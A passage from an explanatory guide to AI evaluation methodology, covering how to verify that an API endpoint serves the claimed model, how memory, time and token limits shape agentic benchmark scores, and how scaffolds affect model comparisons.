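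Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the problem because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This is plausible, since even if misrouted answers scored 10 points lower, the average score would have fallen by less than 0.1 points at the start and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 1.6-point drop takes about 14 runs in each of the two groups being compared. The effect was also uneven, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the request before. An agent's whole run could take place on the wrong servers while the next run was normal.

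Misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud. A tester who compared the two services on 31 August might well have found a difference and blamed Amazon, even though the fault was in the service used as the reference.

### Checks before a test

The tester should first fix the route her requests take, or she won't know which system she is checking. With an aggregator, this means naming one provider and switching off the fallback to others. *KBF* (2026), a method for identifying the model behind an API, does this for its reference measurements. OpenRouter also sells endpoints, introduced in *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), that use only providers with better tool-calling records. These may suit a customer, but OpenRouter still chooses among several providers.

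The next cheapest check is to reproduce a score that the developer has published, using the developer's settings. For example, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports 98.4% on AIME 2025 for the official API, averaged over 32 runs at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 98,304 tokens per answer. Randomness between runs contributes only about 0.4 points to the error of such an average, so an average of 95% almost certainly indicates a problem with either the endpoint or the tester's setup. When the Kimi team investigated complaints about low scores, a significant share came from wrong sampling settings. It also helps to record the number of tokens per answer, because the lowest-scoring endpoints in Artificial Analysis' index produced roughly half as many as the reference.

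This check can also expose a seller who serves a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They audited three of the resellers. On the medical test MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API, while the model sold under that name scored about 37% through each reseller. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. Such identification is probabilistic, and a low score alone doesn't show whether a reseller substituted a model or served the right one badly, though either would mislead a researcher who attributes the results to Gemini.

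If the score doesn't match, or the developer has published none for a comparable task, the tester can then run the same prompts on the endpoint and on a reference. For an open model, the best reference is a local deployment that follows the developer's recipe. For a closed model, the only options are the developer's API or an official cloud partner. Epoch notes that developers' own APIs often give weaker guarantees of data security than other providers', so a tester may not want to run a private benchmark on them.

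Some developers supply a ready-made comparison, called a vendor verifier. Moonshot AI says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that it built one because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and customers had no easy way to check. The verifier sends a fixed set of requests to an endpoint and measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does through Moonshot's API, and whether the calls have a valid format.

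vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts what happened when an engineer ran the verifier on his own deployment of Kimi K2. Out of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. His deployment produced 218. vLLM had silently discarded an argument, so the prompts lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model simply carried on with plain text. Empty messages in the history reached the model as fragments of code. A strict parser also threw away calls whose identifiers deviated slightly from the official pattern. After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

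Much of the remaining gap arose because the model sometimes called tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's API prevents this with an extra component that blocks the tokens for such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. A provider can therefore run the published weights correctly and still fall short of the official API.

Moonshot's newer verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, adds tests of image input, sampling settings and long answers. The long-answer tests can reveal quantisation losses that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each. A verifier covers only the models it was written for, and since most of its tests are public, a provider could tune its service to them.

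### Comparing two endpoints statistically

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that works for any model and any kind of prompt. It asks whether two endpoints draw their answers from the same probability distribution. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the endpoint and ten from a trusted reference, with the same settings. She then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character. From these counts she calculates

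D = (average within the reference's answers) + (average within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 11. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To see whether 4 is unusually large, the tester pools the answers, splits them randomly into two new groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a value of 4 or more, she concludes that the endpoints differ.

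In simulations, this test caught quantised and watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. It caught outright swaps between models every time, except for pairs within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

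A positive result doesn't identify the change or show that it does any harm. On a coding task, D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also change the distribution, for instance through a default system prompt or a penalty on repeated words. An auditor looking for fraud therefore has to compare an endpoint with a range of legitimate setups.

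A negative result has several blind spots:

- The test considers each position separately. An endpoint that answers "ab" or "cd" with equal probability has the same letters at each position, equally often, as one that answers "ad" or "cb". D is zero for this pair, however many answers the tester collects.
- It has little power to tell 16-bit weights from full precision.
- The published audits used answers of 50 or 250 tokens, which can't reveal an output limit of 30,000 tokens or a fault with very long prompts.
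- It needs a trusted reference. For a closed model, the tester may have only older answers from the same API, so she can detect a change but not a fault that was there from the start.
- It is weak when only some requests go to another model. If a share ε of them does, the endpoint's average output moves a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute. D is a squared distance, so it shrinks to ε² of its value for a full swap. With 10% of requests diverted, D is 1% as large, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers.

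Newer methods for partial substitution look for individual suspicious answers instead. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), q is the probability that an answer from the substitute gives itself away. The chance of missing the substitution in m requests is then about e^(−εqm), and for a 5% chance of missing it the auditor needs

m = ln(20)/(εq) requests.

For a very small Qwen model served in 4 bits instead of 16, q was 0.42 with prompts that allow many different answers. If 10% of requests go to the 4-bit version, m is about 72. This is a minimum, because one suspicious answer could be a false alarm and so isn't enough to show that a provider served the wrong model. With prompts that allow few answers, q fell to 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%, so the method didn't work.

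These checks only show how an endpoint behaves when they are run. Providers can update their software or reroute traffic without notice, so a tester whose benchmark takes several days should run the same short check at the beginning and end, and store the date, provider, settings and raw answers with the scores.

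## Setting memory, time and token limits

After confirming that an endpoint serves the right model, a tester still has to decide how much memory, time and computation the agent gets for each task. These limits partly determine what an agentic test measures. Tight limits favour agents that find efficient solutions, while agents that can make good use of more resources do better under loose ones. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but a reader can't tell from the score alone which one the tester chose.

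### Two settings for memory

Container software has two separate memory settings. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount the host machine reserves for a container. The *kill threshold* is the amount at which the software shuts the container down, which ends the agent's attempt. A container can use more than its guaranteed allocation, up to the kill threshold, when the host has spare memory.

Suppose a task's specification says 2 GB, and the tester uses that number for both the guaranteed memory and the kill threshold. If a compiler briefly needs 2.1 GB, the system kills the container, even if the agent's code is correct. With a guarantee of 2 GB and a kill threshold of 6 GB, the same run would continue.

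Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, even though both setups followed the benchmark's resource specification. In Anthropic's runs, up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. The specification recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed any that exceeded it, while the leaderboard's container provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

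### Anthropic's experiment

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results at the three most informative levels:

| Resource cap | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × specification | 5.8% | – |
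| 3 × specification | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cap had no effect.)

Increasing resources up to three times the specification mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from runs that had previously failed without crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run memory-intensive subprocesses and test suites.

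In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, agents must fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing Python's standard data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight cap the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. A tight cap therefore favours the second group, although a programmer with an ordinary computer would probably consider the first approach sensible.

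The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at several memory levels, and the score was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline. On Terminal-Bench, the effect on other Claude models was in the same direction but varied in size. Anthropic says that the trend seems to hold for other companies' models but that it has not tested them rigorously. A memory cap can change a ranking if it penalises one developer's models more than another's.

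### Calibrating the cap

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a resource guarantee and a kill threshold for each task, and that testers set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the specification meets this rule and removes about two-thirds of infrastructure errors, while still limiting what an agent can do by brute force. Other benchmarks will need different multiples, so testers should publish the one they used.

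The rule is weak when the experiment is small, because almost any two settings will then score within noise of each other. Anthropic's own scores varied by just under 2 points over the moderate range of caps, so a threefold cap could still raise a score by a point or two. The tester therefore needs enough runs to detect the smallest difference that matters to her, as she does when comparing chips.

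Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. Moderate changes in resources add variation on top of ordinary sampling error, which Anthropic puts at 1 to 2 points. Many published scores have a larger sampling error. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from one of the benchmark's sponsors, gives margins of 2.4 to 3.8 points for run-to-run variation alone. Two entries on that page could differ by 3 points by chance even if they ran on identical machines.

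Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, applied Anthropic's method. The Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Because the new limits changed the test, the team requires new runs instead of carrying over old scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, also devised the method and ran the calibration experiments for Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the new version is not an independent check on his findings.

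Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 had the most trouble with this length limit and sometimes ran out of time as well. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens. After a tester relaxes one limit, another may stop the agent, so testers need to record why each run ended.

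### Time limits

Time limits are easy to set and explain, but they make a score depend on everything that affects speed, including the provider's servers. Anthropic noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API slowed under heavy traffic. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests. Outside testers usually can't, so Anthropic suggests that they run tests at different times of day and over several days.

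Scaffolds also differ in speed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, replacing OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. The paper concludes that the model could solve these tasks in either scaffold but ran out of time in the slower one.

A leaderboard has to enforce its time limits for its rankings to be meaningful. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock Labs submitted an apparent top score after setting the limit to 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks allowed 5 minutes, so this gave its agent more time on 75 of 80 tasks and less on 3. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry but believed the company had submitted it in good faith. Within days, OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and its agent again ranked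 first, so the extra time was not the reason for its rank.

Testers also have to decide whether to tell the agent its limit, as Terminal-Bench has done since version 3.0. An agent that knows it has ten minutes can choose a quick method instead of running out of time halfway through a thorough one. Terminal-Bench (2026) sets no limits on time, memory or processors for its separate series of Challenges. Agents there often started full test suites lasting over 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough.

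### Drawing score against budget

A token budget does not depend on server speed, but testers must specify which tokens they count. Because the model processes the whole history again at every turn, the total number of tokens it processes grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the history after 100 turns is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million in total. A budget of 10 million total tokens therefore runs out much sooner than a budget of 10 million output tokens.

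Instead of guessing the right budget, a tester can give every run a large one and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. For any smaller budget t, she then calculates

score(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

and plots the result with t on a logarithmic scale, so that each step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. One set of long runs produces the whole curve. If the curve is flat at its right-hand end, a larger budget would probably add little. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens.

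METR, a research organisation, used such a graph to check one of its results. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, often 50%. While comparing scaffolds, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The graph, which counted every unfinished run as a failure, did not level off clearly, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The estimated time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget was probably not an important factor.

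The second measurement was necessary because a curve can be misleading near the token limit. METR's agents receive messages about how many tokens they have left. An agent that is about to run out may submit whatever it has, which produces a burst of late successes that looks like continuing progress. For the same reason, results from the first 8 million tokens of a 32-million-token run may not show how an agent would perform if it were told from the start that it had only 8 million.

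McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give a numerical test for a plateau. It uses the score at the full budget and at half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, g estimates how many points a tenfold increase would add if growth continued at the same rate. A score that rises from 52% to 53% over the last doubling gives g = 3.3. The paper describes any value below 1 as weak remaining growth.

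This threshold is very sensitive to chance. The group ran each task five times under each condition, for a total of 430 runs on its 86 Terminal-Bench tasks. There, g = 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling, or 1.3 runs out of 430, so two late successes put a model above the threshold. On the 12 problems the group used from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a single late success gives g = 5.5. With so few runs, one lucky attempt can look like growth, so testers should repeat the longest runs before relying on the test.

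### Which tests reward more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with budgets well above the usual. They increased some budgets much more than others, so the last column of this table, calculated from their figures, adjusts for the difference.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Tested budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
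|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper says that scores on its two software benchmarks would rise little beyond the usual budgets. For Terminal-Bench, this is true only because the researchers raised the budget by little more than a third. The score was still rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were above the plateau threshold at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores do level off, probably because an agent gains little from more work when it cannot check its answer.

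The procedure also made success easier. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half the runs, agents learned after each submission whether it was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. That setup is appropriate for simulating an attacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, but not a doctor, who gets no such confirmation before acting on an answer.

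A flat curve may also be an artefact of the setup. If the scaffold can't shorten a history that has outgrown the model's context window, the agent stops making progress even if it hasn't reached its token limit. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this by having the model summarise earlier turns whenever the history exceeded 130,000 tokens. A limit on turns or time can also flatten the curve.

### Cyber tests at rising budgets

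The budget matters most when a low score might reassure a government or developer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) presented tests with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

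Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add around 5.4 points. Every further gain of that size therefore costs twice as much as the one before. A single attempt at AISI's limit still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, running 71 tasks with five attempts each comes to about $3,550 per model.

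AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates that an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that would take a human expert twice as long. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest, hardest tasks first. For example, The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

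For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The measured speed of AI progress therefore depends partly on the tester's token budget. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because, when AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

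AISI still uses the low token limit for some purposes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a constant cap of 2.5 million tokens makes results comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap makes the test harder when the tasks have become too easy, but the test then measures whether a model can do a task within the token limit, rather than whether it can do the task at all.

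Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at a task:

- With a cap of $1 per attempt, one succeeds, for a total of $10. The cost per success is $10.
- With a cap of $4, five succeed, for a total of $30. The cost per success is $6.
- With a cap of $16, six succeed, but the four failures use up their whole budget and the total reaches $84. The cost per success is $14.

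The lowest point, here at $4, is useful for judging whether an attack is worth an attacker's money. AISI also recommends it for estimating capability without overspending. But stopping there is too early to estimate the most a model can do, because the sixth success came only after that point. Late successes like this one led AISI to call for larger budgets.

### Equal tokens, equal money and equal time

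When a researcher compares models under "the same budget", she has to choose what to equalise. Consider three hypothetical models whose scores rise by 5 points with each doubling of tokens:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 1 million tokens | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| Price per million tokens | $8 | $1 | $4 |
| Tokens processed per hour | 1 million | 0.5 million | 4 million |
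| **Score with equal tokens (1 million)** | **50%** | 44% | 42% |
| **Score with equal money ($8)** | 50% | **59%** | 47% |
| **Score with equal time (1 hour)** | 50% | 39% | **52%** |

Model B can use 8 million tokens for $8, which is three doublings and adds 15 points. Model C can use 4 million tokens in an hour and gains 10 points. Each model scores higher in one of the comparisons, although the models are the same in both.

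Equal money is the right basis for a company with a fixed budget, and equal time for a security team that has to repair a fault within an hour. Equal tokens may look like the neutral choice, but models split text into tokens differently, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. (Whether cost could serve as a general unit of measurement is a question for a later section.)

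A spending cap can affect how models rank on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which models try to speed up existing programs. According to Epoch AI, a model has a fixed budget for each of 154 tasks. It repeatedly edits, runs and times its code, and the fastest correct version counts. Under a cap of one dollar, a model whose tokens cost ten times as much gets about a tenth as many tokens, and so fewer chances to improve its code. AlgoTune scores models by the harmonic mean of their speedups, which gives most weight to the lowest ones. A model that makes one program ten times faster but runs out of money before improving a second one scores only 2/(1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.8. An expensive model can therefore rank below a cheaper one even if it would write faster code given the same number of attempts. To find out whether this has happened, a tester would have to run both models again with a higher cap.

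Token prices differ enough between models that comparing them by tokens and by cost can give different results. In Snorkel AI's results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved 58.2% of tasks with about 1.5 billion tokens, but Astra's run cost $3,300 and Sol's cost $600. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.6 points more than Sol but used 13 times as many tokens and cost 12 times as much. These results don't show whether Sonnet or Sol would lead if both were limited to $600, because that depends on how many of Sonnet's successes came late in its runs.

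A limit on turns can favor a different model than a limit on tokens. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score, but Sol took more actions and used about half as many tokens, so a tight cap on turns would have lowered Sol's score more, and a tight cap on tokens would have lowered Fable's more. Artificial Analysis lists output tokens, cost and time per task separately for each model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so readers can choose the comparison that fits their purpose. It estimates time by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed, which leaves out time spent compiling code or running tests.

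## Choosing a scaffold for comparing models

Even with equal limits, a comparison is unfair if one model works in a better scaffold than the other. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues collected. The six leading models in the SEAL scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other, so a model tested in Claude Code could outscore a stronger one tested in SEAL.

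Other experiments have found almost no difference between scaffolds. For a researcher who only wants to know which model is better, a scaffold's average effect matters less than whether it helps some models more than others, because only an uneven effect can change the ranking.

### What a scaffold decides

Zhang and colleagues built three scaffolds for fixing software bugs, called minimal, improved and full. The scaffolds differ in most of the ways that affect a score.

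The minimal scaffold adds every step to the history, up to about 200,000 tokens. The improved one limits the history to 32,000 tokens, keeping the recent steps, summarising the older ones and retrieving up to five old steps that look relevant. Agents in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then lost track of it in the long history or ran out of steps. The format of the history can also matter. Zhu and colleagues explain that some scaffolds put actions, results and errors in separate labelled fields, while others run them together as one chat.

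The minimal scaffold also offers every available tool, with long descriptions, while the improved one offers only the relevant tools, with short descriptions. Extra tools can lower an agent's success rate. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the software company Vercel, whose agent went from 80% to 100% success after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2.

When a command fails, the minimal scaffold passes on the raw error message and does not retry. The improved scaffold puts the error into a standard format. After a timeout, a rate limit or a network fault, it tries up to three times, waiting longer each time, so a brief network fault is less likely to derail the agent.

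The full scaffold also makes the model review its work at every step, checks for repeated actions and contradictions, and can return to an earlier saved state when something goes wrong. Agents in the improved scaffold sometimes submitted a patch that fixed the bug but broke another feature, or treated a test command as useful evidence even though it had run no tests. The full scaffold often caught such mistakes before submission.

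Finally, the scaffold determines when the work ends. Interactive products leave part of that decision to the user, which can cause problems in an automated test, where there is no user. METR found that GPT-5, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work.

Some scaffolds contain faults. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, HAL, that ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. One benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation instead of a blank, which lowered their scores. Another scaffold, for the customer-service test tau-bench, could inflate scores because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself, and the HAL team had to discard the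 results.

### Common designs

In a *ReAct* scaffold, the model reasons about the task, takes one action, sees the result and repeats. Most agent scaffolds are variations on this loop. Codex stays close to the basic loop but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code adds to-do lists and lets the main agent start subagents that search the code or plan the next steps.

In a *planner-then-executor* scaffold, the model first writes a plan without using any tools. It then receives the plan in a fresh prompt, along with the tools to carry it out. The plan can keep a long task on course, but the model writes it before opening any files or web pages.

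In a *rater* design, some model calls judge the output of others. One version has a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that reviews progress and either sends the work back for revision or ends the run. METR's Triframe scaffold uses raters before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one.

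### Evidence for large effects

Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of their three scaffolds. GLM-5.1 scored 13 points higher in the full scaffold than in the minimal one, and the other two models each scored 8.5 points higher. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports a larger gap. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and methods, then gave 139 questions to five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater scaffold, a 28-point gap.

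The 28-point gap leaves out runs that crashed because of a fault in the provider's interface, which affected nearly a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions with the rater scaffold. It is accurate only if those runs would have gone as well as the rest. If they count as wrong, the gap is 14 points. The gap also combines the effect of the scaffolds' design with the effect of their tools, because ReAct came with a full web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

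Comparing the two scaffolds with identical tools is cleaner, and their results also differed for at least one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 22.6% of the easier questions with the planner-then-executor scaffold, clearly fewer than with the rater scaffold.

The largest gaps between scaffolds come from HAL. According to Zhang and colleagues, its leaderboard uses the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini to compare SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for such tasks, with a generalist scaffold that the HAL team uses for several benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points. Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialist scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers.

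Epoch AI reports smaller differences on the full SWE-bench Verified, of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Evidence for small effects

METR tested whether it underestimates models by running them in its general-purpose scaffolds when they have a *native scaffold*, one that the developer built or tuned for its own models. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

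To see how far chance could explain the differences, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from the native scaffolds.

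According to the report, a few changes to METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex, such as prompts that discourage the agents from giving up early, could make them moderately better. The results are therefore evidence against a very large advantage for native scaffolds, but they don't show that the scaffolds perform equally well.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of scaffold affected token use much more than pass rates. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. For each model, pass rates in different scaffolds were within 8 points of each other, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had characteristic failures that appeared with both models. For instance,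 agents in OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while those in OpenHands-SDK often failed at verification or reached the turn limit.

Under a tight token budget, a cost difference of this size could easily become a score difference.

### Why the results differ

The gap between the best and worst scaffold depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. HAL's generalist scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and GPT-5 solved only 12% of the bug-fixing tasks with it. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold lacks retries and checks by design. Excluding the minimal scaffold reduces the gap from 13 points to 9 for GLM-5.1, from 8.5 to 5 for GPT-5.4 and from 8.5 to 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

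METR's baselines were much stronger. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR happened to compare each model's native scaffold with the better of two good alternatives. The stronger baselines probably explain why Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro but nothing in METR's test, although the tasks also differed.

The type of task affects which parts of a scaffold matter. An agent may be unable to answer a GAIA question without a web browser, whereas most terminal tasks need little more than a command line, which every coding scaffold provides. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to lose information or repeat a mistake. But task length alone can't explain the conflict, because METR's suite also contains long tasks.

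Scaffolds also affect some models more than others. In Starace's experiment, they changed GPT-5.5's score by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Those gaps may be noise, because the highest and lowest of three uncertain scores almost always differ. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions once the crashed runs were removed, but on the harder ones the strongest model, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap.

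Sample size matters most for the moderate effects. On 50 tasks, HAL's 34-point gaps are differences of 17 tasks, far more than chance would produce. Vats and Golev's 8-point difference is four tasks, so smaller differences between their scaffolds could have gone unnoticed. Figures introduced by "up to" are usually too high, because they are the largest of many noisy estimates.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

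Zhang and colleagues use their results to argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. These are the average pass rates from their experiment:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
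| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The argument is based on a comparison of variances. GLM-5.1's three scores differ from their average by −5.7, −1.7 and +7.3 points, so their variance (the mean squared difference) is 29.6 squared points. The variance is 12.2 for GPT-5.4 and 13.7 for Kimi K2.6. The average of the three variances, 18.48, measures how much scores vary when only the scaffold changes.

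The same calculation down each column gives 1.72 for the minimal scaffold, 1.17 for the improved one and 4.22 for the full one. Their average, 2.37, measures how much scores vary when only the model changes. The ratio of 18.48 to 2.37 is 7.8.

Both numbers include the *interaction*, the part of a score that depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. Subtracting the variance of the averages in the table isolates it. For scaffolds this is 18.5 minus 16.7, and for models 2.4 minus 0.6, both of which leave 1.8. So about three quarters of the measured model variance (1.8 of the 2.4) comes from differences between models that change with the scaffold, or from noise. The other quarter comes from differences between the models' overall averages.

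The ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to test. They picked three models with nearly the same score on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which kept the model variance low, and increased the scaffold variance by building scaffolds that ranged from weak to strong. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 15 points lower with every scaffold, the scaffold variance would be the same, but the model variance would be about 62 and the ratio would be 0.3. Leaving out the minimal scaffold would reduce the ratio to 3.3. The contrast also looks larger in variances than in standard deviations, where the ratio is 2.8.

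Zhang and colleagues say the ratio is not universal, but the experiment supports a modest version of their argument. When models perform similarly, switching from a weak scaffold to a strong one can easily matter more than the choice of model.

### Did the ranking change, or was it chance?

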